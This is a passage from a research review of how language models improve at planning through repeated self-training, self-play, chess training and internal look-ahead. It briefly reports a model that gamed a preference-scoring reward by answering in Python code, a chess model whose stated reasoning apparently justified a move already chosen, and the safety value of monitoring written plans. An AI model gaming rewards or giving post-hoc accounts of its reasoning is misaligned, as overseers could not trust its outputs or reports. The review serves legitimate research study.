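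The length limit makes the new ability narrower than the scores suggest. Before GRPO, Qwen could simplify almost every circuit whose solution fitted within the limit, so it might have solved some of the harder ones with a higher limit. Abdulsalam and colleagues didn't test this. GRPO certainly taught the model to write shorter solutions, but the circuit results are weaker evidence that it learned to solve problems it couldn't have solved at any length.

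Combining steps is also different from searching. A model that replaces "qiq" with "a" has compressed two known steps into one, which doesn't require comparing moves, recognising a dead end or returning to an earlier choice. The researchers didn't measure whether the model did any of these things. They compare the shortcuts to the patterns that chess experts learn to recognise.

Such shortcuts could still make search easier, because a shorter plan has fewer places to go wrong. In the earlier example with a 20% chance of success per step, shortening a ten-step plan to five combined steps would cut the average number of independent attempts needed to succeed from nearly ten million to 3,125. The model gained something like the ability of AlphaGo Zero's network to choose a good move without searching, which is also useful during a search.

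## Repeated rounds, self-made tasks and chess, 2025 to 2026

AlphaGo Zero kept improving for 40 days because each version of its network produced better training games for the next. Most of the language models described so far went through only a few rounds of self-training, too few to tell whether the rounds build on one another as they did in Go. In 2025 and 2026, researchers ran more rounds on planning puzzles, had models write their own tasks or play against themselves, and trained models on chess, the game closest to Go that they have studied in detail.

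### Five generations of planning

Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, repeated rejection fine-tuning on three planning puzzles, with 1,000 tasks in each. The Blocksworld tasks have up to ten blocks and the Sokoban tasks up to seven boxes. In the third puzzle, Rovers, up to five robots on Mars collect samples, take pictures and send back the results. The model was Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, and each generation worked like this:

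1. The model reads the rules and a task in a formal planning language, with two solved examples from other puzzles, and writes its reasoning and a plan.
2. A program checks every plan, and the researchers discard the failures.
3. They add the successes to those of earlier generations and keep one per task, choosing the shortest plan or, in a tie, the one with the least reasoning.
4. They fine-tune the original Qwen3-4B on this collection to make the next generation.

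The table shows how many of the 1,000 tasks each generation solved, averaged over three runs.

| | Base model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 52 | 110 | 132 | 149 | 142 | 154 |
| Rovers | 41 | 131 | 201 | 207 | 192 | 206 |
| Sokoban | 33 | 58 | 73 | 80 | 94 | 97 |

The fifth generation solved 196% more tasks than the base model in Blocksworld, 401% more in Rovers and 196% more in Sokoban. It still failed about 85% of the Blocksworld tasks, 79% of the Rovers tasks and 90% of the Sokoban tasks.

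By the third generation, the model had made all of its gain in Rovers, 95% of it in Blocksworld and 74% in Sokoban. This is close to the 2023 prediction that gains end after two or three rounds, although Sokoban kept improving. In runs of up to ten generations, progress slowed after the fifth, but the researchers saw no sign of the model getting worse.

Later generations found longer plans. The base model's Blocksworld plans mostly had 20 steps or fewer, while the fifth generation found many with up to 35. The amount of reasoning hardly changed, so longer written searches probably don't explain why the model solved more tasks.

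The model also became more consistent. The base model solved an average of 52 Blocksworld tasks per run but only 5 in all three runs, so most of its successes depended on chance. By the fifth generation, the number solved in all three runs had risen to 38 in Blocksworld and from 1 to 105 in Rovers. Corrêa and colleagues didn't report how many tasks the base model could solve given many attempts, so we can't tell how much of the improvement was new ability and how much was greater reliability.

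They also tested each generation on the same tasks from which they had collected solutions. If one generation solved a task by luck, the next could memorise the solution in training and repeat it in the test. Memorisation can't have been very effective, though, because the fifth generation trained on solutions to 356 different Blocksworld tasks and solved only 154 tasks per run. A test on new tasks would have shown how much of the skill was general.

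In another Blocksworld experiment, the researchers kept the failed attempts in the training set. After five generations, the model solved 79 tasks, up from 52, using 4,017 attempts instead of 356. The researchers suggest that it learned to handle the formal language and follow the instructions better. The model therefore made about a quarter of the full gain without any check on whether the plans worked.

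### Why discarding failures is a form of reinforcement learning

Corrêa and colleagues prove that fine-tuning on successes changes a model in the same direction as REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm, when the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Failures contribute nothing, as in the update that Zelikman and colleagues derived for STaR. The REINFORCE and fine-tuning updates differ only in size, because REINFORCE averages over all attempts and fine-tuning averages over only the successes. With 52 successes in 1,000 attempts, the REINFORCE update is 5.2% as large as the fine-tuning update, which a higher learning rate could offset.

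The proof also covers solutions saved from earlier generations. If these make up a fraction λ of the training data, a correct solution has a weight proportional to

(1 − λ) + λ × p(solution | earlier model) / p(solution | current model)

If half the data is old and the earlier model was twice as likely as the current one to write a certain solution, that solution's weight is 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5. Solutions that the current model has become less likely to write therefore count for more, which helps to preserve them.

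The experiment differs slightly from the proof because it keeps only the shortest plan for each task, whereas the proof's reward of 1 or 0 treats all valid plans alike. Keeping the shortest plan lets the model imitate plans a little better than its average output, as Searchformer's training did. It can't help with a task that every generation fails.

The researchers also considered what happens when people publish a model's successful answers online and a company trains the next model on them. They argue that this amounts to reinforcement learning with a reward nobody designed, because the reward depends on what users choose to share. They warn that such a reward could conflict with the model's safety training.

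### Models that write their own tasks

A fixed set of 1,000 tasks can run out of useful problems, whereas a Go program that plays itself always has an opponent of its own strength. Researchers tried to get the same effect with language models by having one copy of the model write tasks for another. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) counts such a system as self-improving even if it uses an outside verifier, as long as it runs without continuous human supervision and each round builds on the last. The systems differ most in how they determine whether an answer is right.

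Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used the programming language Python as the judge. Their model writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The model then practises three kinds of task:

- predicting the output from the program and the input;
- finding an input that gives a certain output;
- writing a program that fits several examples of inputs and outputs.

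The second kind of task is the closest to search, because the model tried one input after another until the output matched. Its answers lengthened the most on these tasks during training.

The model earns a reward for writing a task as well as for solving one. If the solver succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts, the reward for writing the task is 1 − p, except that a task the solver never solves, such as an impossible one, earns 0. A task it solves once in ten tries earns 0.9.

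The process started from a single trivial program that returns its input. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 coding model raised its average score on programming and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 problems collected by people, scored 48.6. Larger models gained more, with increases of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters and 13.2 at 14 billion. On tasks like those in training, the two larger models kept improving after 200 training steps, but the smallest did not. Llama 3.1 gained only 3.2 points and sometimes wrote disturbing reasoning, which Zhao and colleagues call an "uh-oh moment".

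Python checks answers to hard tasks as reliably as answers to easy ones. The rules of Go are similarly reliable, but relying on Python limits the model to tasks that a program can check.

### When the model's own vote is the judge

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, removed the outside judge. One copy of a model, the Challenger, writes mathematics problems, and another, the Solver, answers each one ten times. The Solver's most common answer counts as correct. If a fraction p of the answers agree with it, the Challenger earns

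1 − 2 × |p − ½|

This reward is highest when half the answers agree. A penalty for similar questions encourages variety. The Solver then trains with GRPO on questions where three to seven of the ten answers agreed, and the two copies repeat the process.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B. The first column of figures is its average score on mathematics benchmarks. The second is the share of the Solver's majority answers that Google's Gemini judged correct.

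| Round | Mathematics score | Majority answers judged right |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6 | |
| 1 | 48.1 | 71.0% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56.2% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 48.8% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42.2% |

About 85% of the total gain came in the first round, and the fourth round undid part of that total. The *R-Zero* project page shows a similar pattern for an 8-billion-parameter model over three rounds, with scores rising from 49.2 to 53.4, then 53.8, then 54.7. A 0.6-billion-parameter model scored highest after one round.

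Accuracy falls because the Challenger earns the most reward for questions on which the Solver's answers disagree, and a majority vote is least reliable on those questions. In Go, by contrast, a stronger opponent makes the game harder to win, but the score stays just as accurate.

But wrong answers may not be the main reason for the decline. The smallest model began to get worse when 70.6% of its majority answers were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving at 48.8%. This comparison isn't conclusive, because fewer errors may be enough to harm a small model. Huang and colleagues suggest that training only on self-made data may also reduce a model's variety or amplify its biases. Variety does matter, since removing the penalty for similar questions lowered the larger model's mathematics score from 49.1 to 45.8.

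Using a single model for both roles gave worse results. Its score peaked after one round, and by the third only 32.6% of its majority-vote answers were right. The researchers suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself.

Variety can also disappear when the judge is reliable. In a Stanford student project, *CS224R Final Report*, a model wrote number puzzles for another model to solve, and a program checked the answers. The puzzles became too similar. Rewarding variety and adding some puzzles from an existing collection brought accuracy to 58.3%, compared with 59.0% for training on the collection alone. The solver still failed on puzzles with five or six numbers.

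Later systems often bring in some outside information. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) keeps R-Zero's loop but gives the challenger a few human-written examples. *Agent0* lets its models use tools. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains models to answer questions by looking things up, and what they find can correct their mistakes. Other systems extend self-play to tasks without a clear right answer. *G-Zero* (2026) applies it to open-ended writing, and *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the challenger and solver.

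### Playing against itself

A game's rules provide an exact way to judge the result. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on noughts and crosses, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn Poker, a form of poker with only three cards. One model plays both sides, writing out its reasoning before each move, and learns only from the final result. Training makes everything the winning side wrote more likely, much as the 2016 AlphaGo's training made the winner's moves more likely. SPIRAL uses no tree search.

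The two sides in a game may not have equal chances. Suppose the first player in noughts and crosses wins 60% of games, loses 20% and draws the rest. If a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, the first player's average result is +0.4 and its opponent's is −0.4. Liu and colleagues subtract each side's average from its result, so a win counts as +0.6 for the first player and +1.4 for the second. The models trained for 400 steps with this correction, but without it they stopped writing out their reasoning after about 200 steps, a failure the researchers call "thinking collapse".

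Qwen3-4B's average on eight reasoning benchmarks rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, though none of the training tasks resembled the test questions. Training the model to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised the average only to 39.7%. Training against a fixed opponent also worked poorly because the model learned to exploit that opponent's habits, which supports the idea that an opponent should improve with the learner.

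What the model learned is less clear. Training only on Kuhn Poker raised the average to 43.4%, although a game with three cards can't teach much mathematics. The researchers found the same habits in the model's games and its mathematics answers, such as considering cases separately and calculating expected values. The games may have led the model to use these habits more often without teaching it anything new. Llama 3.1, which had already been trained to follow instructions, gained only 2 points. The experiment used about 51,000 training samples, which is small by AlphaGo Zero's standards.

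In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025), Kuba, Gu and colleagues at Meta tried a competition without exact rules. One model writes instructions and answers them, and a second model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, scores the answers. When writing instructions, the first model gets a higher reward if the answers score badly, so it can benefit from writing impossible requests. After 1,000 rounds, it wrote a request for a submarine that could dive to 100 metres using only the air in a scuba tank.

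Some runs ended in nonsense. With one scoring model, the answerer learned to reply to most requests in Python code, which scored well but didn't help. To prevent this, Kuba and colleagues had the original model rate the quality of each exchange and added the rating to both rewards. They report that training could then continue more or less indefinitely. The trained model's answers beat the original model's in 40.6% of comparisons, almost the same as the 40.9% for ordinary reinforcement learning on an existing set of instructions. Because ties are possible, the original model would win only about a third of comparisons against itself. The tests measured how well the models followed instructions, so they provide no evidence about planning.

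### Chess with an engine as the teacher

Chess has exact rules and strong programs, such as Stockfish, that can rate any move. The experiments here used Stockfish, or a network trained on its ratings, to score the model's moves. They therefore test whether a language model can learn from expert scores, which should be easier than learning from its own wins and losses.

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 19,200 positions from online chess puzzles. The prompt listed the legal moves. They used GRPO in two versions, one that rewarded only the correct move and one that rewarded each move by its chance of winning, as estimated by a chess network that solved 95.4% of the puzzles on its own.

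The graded reward usually worked better, and two of the three models learned nothing useful without it. But all three levelled off at solving 25% to 30% of puzzles, compared with 60% to 80% for human experts. First fine-tuning two of the models on 1,000 explanations by OpenAI's o3 made their reasoning more thorough but didn't raise this limit. The chess network scored every move, so the plateau can't be due to a shortage of feedback on individual moves, which Jang considered a major weakness of ordinary reinforcement learning.

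Hwang and colleagues think the models knew too little about chess to begin with. Before any chess training, they gave the models a position and one to five moves and asked for the resulting position, which a model must be able to work out to search ahead reliably. No model ever answered correctly. The test was strict, since one wrong character in the written position counted as a failure, but the models also did little better than chance at choosing the better of two moves.

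This isn't a fixed limit of language models, since DeepMind's chess model, trained on billions of positions, almost always updated the board correctly. The 19,200 positions used for reinforcement learning may have been far too few to make up for the missing knowledge.

In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) had 13 general-purpose models play more than 800 games. None beat Maia-1100, a program that imitates amateur players and is rated about 1,600 on the chess site Lichess. The strongest model, o3, solved 55.6% of a set of puzzles, compared with 74.6% for Maia-1100 and 14.0% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Companies have since released much stronger models, so these scores don't show how well language models play in late 2026.

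The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on chess discussions and on games from the competition, then used reinforcement learning with Stockfish's ratings as the reward. The model's rating on the competition's scale rose from 1,335 to 1,612 after fine-tuning and to 1,776 after reinforcement learning. A player that chose legal moves at random was rated 1,524. But the model relied on being shown the legal moves, choosing one of Stockfish's top three moves 40.2% of the time with the list and 20.2% without it.

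### Best moves and best lines

What a model learns before reinforcement learning also affects how it reasons about chess. Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on different kinds of chess data and then applied reinforcement learning. One kind of data gave only the best move in each position. Another gave the best line, a sequence of four to six moves by alternating players, followed by how much the position should improve. A third described a tree search in words, including bad moves and the reasons for abandoning them.

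Training on written-out searches made the model worse, although similar records had helped models learn Countdown. Dionisopoulos and colleagues attribute this to repetitive wording. After a little training, a small model could predict 71% of the tokens in these texts with near certainty, compared with 24% in the best lines. Most of the training therefore went into stock phrases rather than moves and evaluations. The result is evidence against this format for written searches, and a different one might work better. Small amounts of this data did no harm when mixed with other data, and the mixtures did better overall than the best moves or best lines alone.

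Training on best moves and training on best lines led to similar strength, but reinforcement learning was more stable after training on best lines. The model's reasoning also matched its chosen move more often after training on best lines, as judged by another language model. The researchers suggest that following a line of play teaches a model how moves change the board and how good the resulting positions are, both of which it needs to look ahead.

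Their best model used both kinds of data and beat OpenAI's much larger gpt-oss-120b on several chess tests, but it played poorly against o3 in full games, perhaps because its training included few opening positions. Reinforcement learning made the model choose good moves more often and bad moves less often. It also reduced false statements in the reasoning, even though the reward didn't measure them.

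The model trained on best moves also got stronger during reinforcement learning, but its final move often had little to do with the reasoning before it. The researchers think it may have chosen the move first and then written a justification. If so, the move came from computation inside the network rather than from the written analysis.

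## Planning inside the network without written steps, 2024 to 2026

A network can choose a good move without writing out any analysis, as AlphaGo Zero's policy network did after learning to imitate a tree search. From 2024, researchers studied how far ahead networks look before they write anything, first in chess, then in route-finding puzzles and ordinary text.

### Chess without a search program

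*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind, 2024) tested how much of a chess engine's search a network can learn. Stockfish produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning, one for each legal move in positions from 10 million human games. A transformer with 270 million parameters learned to predict these estimates. It plays the legal move it rates highest, without playing out any continuation. It reached a rating of 2,895 against people in fast games on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Memorization can't explain this, because almost every new game reaches positions that were not in the training data.

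Ruoss and colleagues also held a tournament among programs, including AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program trained the same way as AlphaZero. The ratings in the table cannot be compared with ratings from games against people.

| Program | Network alone | With search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,858 |
| Network trained on Stockfish's estimates | 2,299 | 2,711 (Stockfish itself) |

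The new network was rated 412 points below its teacher, Stockfish, so it would score about 9% against it. It had learned to reproduce much of what Stockfish gets from search, but not all of it. The ratings don't show whether the network looks ahead or combines thousands of rules of thumb, such as "a knight attacking two pieces at once is usually well placed."

### Future moves inside a chess network

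Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested whether Leela's policy network looks ahead when the search program is switched off. The network has 15 layers and represents each of the 64 squares separately, as a language model represents each token. The researchers picked 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker network doesn't, because simple rules of thumb are less likely to solve them. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

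They tested this with activation patching:

1. The network processes the puzzle, and the researchers record the probability it gives the right move.
2. It processes an altered board, for example with one piece removed, on which it no longer prefers that move.
3. It processes the original board again, but the researchers replace the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered board.
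4. If the probability of the right move drops sharply, the network was using information stored on that square.

Jenner and colleagues measured the drop in log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the right move. Patching the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by an average of 1.88 in the tenth layer, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. They also patched 61 other squares in each puzzle. Patching the most sensitive of these lowered the log odds by an average of only 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

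The researchers also found an attention head (a component that copies information between squares) that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. They blocked this connection by setting a single number to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this was enough to lower a probability of 50% to below 18%.

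Finally, they trained a probe, a small program that reads information from a network's activations. In 92% of cases, it correctly identified where the third move would land, compared with 15% for a network with random weights. As with latent planning in text, the probe alone would be weaker evidence than the patching, because the network might not use the information the probe reads.

Jenner and colleagues followed one line of play per puzzle and didn't test whether the network compares several lines, which they would call search. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found effects from the fifth move and weak ones from the seventh. On 609 puzzles with an alternative line, disturbing the squares that mattered to one line often made the network choose the other. This suggests that the network considers both lines, but not that it follows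 one, finds that it fails and then drops it.

Leela's network is good evidence that training on the results of tree searches can teach a network to look ahead. But neither study compared it with a network trained only on wins and losses, so we can't tell whether training on search results was necessary.

### When the network drops the right move

A network can compute the right move in a middle layer and still output a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read out the move that Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, a middle layer chose the winning move but the final layer did not. The full network solved 23,601 puzzles of the same kind.

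Patching and probing showed that look-ahead worked normally in the puzzles the network got wrong. Most of the solutions began with a sacrifice, which the later layers usually replaced with a quiet, safer move. When the researchers pushed the activations away from safe play, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

In 97% of these cases, the network's value estimate was higher for the position after the winning move than for the position after the move it chose. A tree search that visited both positions would probably correct the mistake, so search can help even when the network has already found the winning move.

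### The path-star graph

Language models learn mostly by predicting the next token, not by imitating a search. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a simple puzzle to show how this training can fail to teach planning. The puzzle uses a path-star graph, in which several separate paths of equal length lead out from a central point. The model gets a shuffled list of the links, the central point as the start, and the end of one path as the goal, and has to write out the path between them.

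Suppose the links are 5–2, 5–8, 2–7, 8–1, 7–4 and 1–9, the start is 5 and the goal is 9. The start links to both 2 and 8, which look equally good at that point. There is only one way back from the goal, through 1 and 8 to 5, so the answer is 5, 8, 1, 9.

During training, the model is given the correct earlier points when it predicts each new one. After 5 and 8, it can predict 1 by finding the link that starts with 8, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's cues. Once the model has learned the cheat, only the choice between 2 and 8 still requires planning.

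That one choice gives the model little help in learning a procedure with several steps. Suppose the path back from the goal takes five steps and the model could use any of four operations at each step. Only one of the 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations reliably gives the right first point. A model that gets four of the five operations right does no better than one that guesses, so training gives it no signal that it is close.

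Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models on 200,000 graphs until the models made no mistakes on the training data. On new graphs of the same shape, the models mostly chose a path at random, so with five paths they were right about a fifth of the time. This happened with transformers trained from scratch, with the pretrained GPT-2, and with Mamba, which has a different architecture. When the researchers gave the models a random first point, they nearly always followed the path from that point to its end, even if it led away from the goal.

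Writing the path backwards from the goal made the task easy to learn. Hiding the earlier points during training, which prevents the cheat, also worked on some of the easier graphs.

In this failure, the model chooses the wrong path at the first step and then follows it perfectly. LeCun described a different failure, in which small errors accumulate over a long answer. With a verifier, the model could find the right one of five paths in about five attempts on average, but the search would then take place through repeated attempts rather than inside the network.

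### Learning from a mix of easy and hard problems

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar and colleagues, 2024) showed that a transformer can learn to find routes through a graph internally if it trains on the right mix of problems. The model had only six layers and output only the next point on the route. Random graphs rarely require looking more than one or two steps ahead, and a model trained on them failed when it had to look further. A model trained on an even mix of problems requiring one to 20 steps was nearly perfect at every distance. A model trained on up to 12 steps could also solve problems requiring 13 or 14, but not more.

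The researchers reconstructed the method from the model's activations. For each point, the model stores a set of other points reachable from it, and each layer merges these sets. If the set for 1 contains 3 and the set for 3 contains 5, merging them adds 5 to the set for 1. Each layer can double the distance covered, so five doublings extend it from one step to 32. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves a similar result for models that write out a depth-first search. Each layer after the second doubles how far such a model can check ahead before each move.

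Merging sets in this way is a form of search, since the model explores many routes before choosing a step. But it explores them all at once, so it never has to backtrack to an earlier choice.

Larger graphs were harder to learn, and neither using larger models nor writing out the search solved this problem. Saparov and colleagues conclude that standard training won't teach future transformers to search. Their experiments used small models trained from scratch, so the results are weak evidence about large language models.

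### The depth ceiling

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) tested whether a model can discover a planning method when every training problem requires the same number of steps. They used path-star graphs with 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10 branches and asked the models only for the first point on the right branch. The models had to answer without writing any reasoning and learned only from the correct final answer.

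For k branches, the researchers defined a model's skill as

(accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Skill is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. With five branches, for example, a model that is right 60% of the time has a skill of 0.5. A model counted as able to plan at a given depth if its skill was clearly above chance for at least one number of branches. The researchers started at a depth of three steps and trained a fresh copy of the model at each new depth until one failed.

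| Model | Examples of the task | Greatest depth |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 1.6 million parameters | 100,000 in training | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10,000 in training | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2,000 in training | 4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10,000 in training | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,000 in training | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 in training | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 in the prompt | 7 |

OpenAI doesn't let customers fine-tune GPT-5.4, so the researchers tested it by prompting, with its reasoning mode off. It reached five steps without examples in the prompt.

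Beyond its limit, a fine-tuned model usually dropped from near-perfect answers to guessing. The number of steps mattered more than the size of the graph. GPT-4o solved graphs with ten branches of three steps, which have 31 points, but not graphs with two branches of six steps, which have only 13. Giving the small transformer 32 layers instead of eight didn't help, although in principle each extra layer could double the number of steps it could plan.

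The small transformer usually learned in two stages. It first learned to name any point next to the start, which is no better than guessing. It then either jumped to near-perfect accuracy or began memorising the training graphs.

The exact limits are less certain than they appear in the table. At five steps, Qwen3-32B succeeded with four or five branches but failed with two, three or ten, while GPT-4o failed only with four. A strict limit on depth wouldn't produce this pattern, so success probably depended partly on chance in each training run. GPT-4o was trained on only 100 examples. It might have managed more steps with more examples, but Xu and colleagues doubt it because more data didn't remove the limit for the open models. GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, and companies have since released stronger models.

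### Discovering a method and carrying it out

Models trained directly on problems of six, seven or eight steps never discovered the method and never did better than guessing. But some models that discovered it on five-step problems could then use it to solve these longer ones, though less reliably as the number of steps increased.

The likely reason is the all-or-nothing feedback, as in Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiments. Outcome-based reinforcement learning has the same difficulty when every attempt in a group fails. But once a model has learned the basic step on shorter problems, it only has to repeat that step more times to solve a longer one. This also explains why Saparov and colleagues succeeded with a mix of short and long problems.

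Models are also limited in how far they can carry out the method. On graphs deeper than those in its training, 95% of Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers were points further along the right branch. In those cases, it had found the branch but hadn't traced it all the way back to the start.

When Xu and colleagues trained models to write out each point on the way back from the goal, all the Qwen models solved 20-step graphs almost perfectly after about 20 training updates. The researchers then trained the small transformer with fewer and fewer written steps, so that it had to do more of the planning internally. This raised its limit to six steps on graphs with two branches, but left it at three on graphs with more branches. They consider the need to write out long plans useful for safety, because people can monitor written plans.

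The small transformer's attention patterns suggest that it traced the path back from the goal. Xu and colleagues call this "backtracking", but only one path leads back, so the model never tries an option and abandons it. The experiment therefore measures how many dependent steps a model can take without writing them down. Internal search would need this ability and would also need to compare alternatives.

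The experiment also doesn't show what models could learn from their own attempts, because the researchers trained them on correct answers instead. They avoided reinforcement learning because it usually lets a model write out its reasoning.

### Planning a rhyme

Ordinary text also sometimes requires a model to prepare for a later word. Hanna and Ameisen describe a 2025 study by Anthropic researchers of how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes rhyming couplets. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". It had an internal representation of "rabbit" before it reached that word. When the researchers altered the representation, both the rhyme and the words leading up to it changed. This meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for latent planning.

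Hanna and Ameisen looked for similar planning in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. On the simpler task of choosing between "a" and "an", only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably wrote "an" when the next word required it. The two smallest models always wrote "a". The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models already represented the coming word, and they wrote "an" more often when the researchers strengthened that representation fivefold.

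Couplets were harder, and the largest model rhymed about 60% of the time. When the researchers altered its representation of the rhyme, it ended the line with the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, but the words leading up to the new rhyme fit it no better than the original words had.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training puts little pressure on models to plan. Even if a model would have written "a" before "accountant", the training text supplies "an", and the model continues from there. In reinforcement learning, it has to continue from its own mistake, which may create more pressure to plan. They didn't test this idea.

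Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for the point in the text at which a model starts relying on a plan. They tested Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters on rhyming couplets. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the break between the two lines could predict the coming rhyme. They then replaced the activations at the break with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the completions switched to the new rhyme. In all the other models, this replacement had almost no effect.

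Those models held information about the rhyme at the line break but didn't use it. They relied on the last word of the first line, which they could still access while writing the second. A probe alone would have suggested that they planned the rhyme at the break. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, because the largest Llama model has more than twice as many parameters as Gemma-3-27B. The Gemma result comes from only five pairs of prompts, with an uncertainty range of 48% to 78%.

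Models seem to hold only limited information about longer stretches of upcoming text. Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Parascopes*, tried to reconstruct the next paragraph from the activations of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model at a paragraph break. Their reconstructions were about as close to the real paragraph as a continuation written from that paragraph's first five tokens. Attempts to recover an outline of the whole text yielded little beyond its general subject. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the next paragraph's topic hardly appeared in the activations until the paragraph break.

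### Changing an answer without writing

Latent-reasoning models run the same layers several times before writing each token, which lets them compute more without writing out steps. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) studies one such model, Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters. Because Huginn was trained with varying numbers of passes through its layers, Cui and Ye could read its current answer after each of 30 passes.

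The model answered 260 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When asked what starfish are classified as, it first favoured "fish" and later switched to "echinoderm", the right answer. In 32% of cases, it favoured one answer for at least three passes before switching to another. The answer it abandoned was usually the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. The new answer was right 52% of the time, compared with 33% for a random choice among the other three options. The model took 54% more passes to settle on an answer when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated to the question.

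Cui and Ye call this search and backtracking, but the question supplies all four options, so the model doesn't have to find a sequence of actions. It can also change its preferred option without returning to an earlier state. A network that gradually adds up evidence for each option would also change its answer whenever one total overtook another. Cui and Ye didn't alter the activations to see whether rejecting the first answer helped the model find the second. A puzzle such as Countdown would provide stronger evidence of search if the model internally abandoned a series of moves after reaching a dead end and then tried a different move.

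## Frontier models against classical planners, 2024 to 2026

Most of the experiments so far used small models or large ones that are now out of date. Researchers have also tested the strongest commercial models against classical planners, programs that search for a plan using a formal description of the rules. In 2023, GPT-4 solved about a third of PlanBench's small Blocksworld problems, and almost none when the problems used misleading names. By 2026, the best language model solved more tasks than any of three leading planners.

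### o1 on PlanBench

*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested o1-preview, an early version of o1, about a week after its release. The model solved 97.8% of 600 Blocksworld problems, while the best ordinary language model, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, solved 62.6%. When the names in the problems were replaced with misleading ones, o1-preview solved 52.8% and no ordinary model reached 5%. When they were replaced with random strings, o1-preview solved 37.3%.

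These problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. o1-preview solved only 23.6% of 110 larger problems that needed at least 20 steps, and most of the ones it solved needed fewer than 28. Given 100 problems with impossible goals, it recognised 27 as impossible and wrote a full plan for 54. Five blocks can stand in only 501 different arrangements, so a systematic search would have shown that the goals were impossible.

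Valmeekam and colleagues guessed that OpenAI had trained o1 in a similar way to AlphaGo, with pieces of reasoning as the moves, but OpenAI has published too little to confirm this. Running o1 on a hundred problems cost $42, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. The classical planner Fast Downward solved all 600 problems on a personal computer, taking about a quarter of a second for each.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

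In June 2025, researchers at Apple argued that reasoning models like o1 still lack general methods for planning. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four puzzles, increasing the size until the models failed. Two of the puzzles caused most of the argument:

- In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
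- In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

Accuracy fell to almost zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. In Tower of Hanoi, this happened at around eight disks, which take 255 moves, but in River Crossing, models mostly failed with only three pairs, which take 11 moves. As the puzzles approached the size at which a model failed, the model wrote less reasoning, although it had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution algorithm for Tower of Hanoi in the prompt didn't help.

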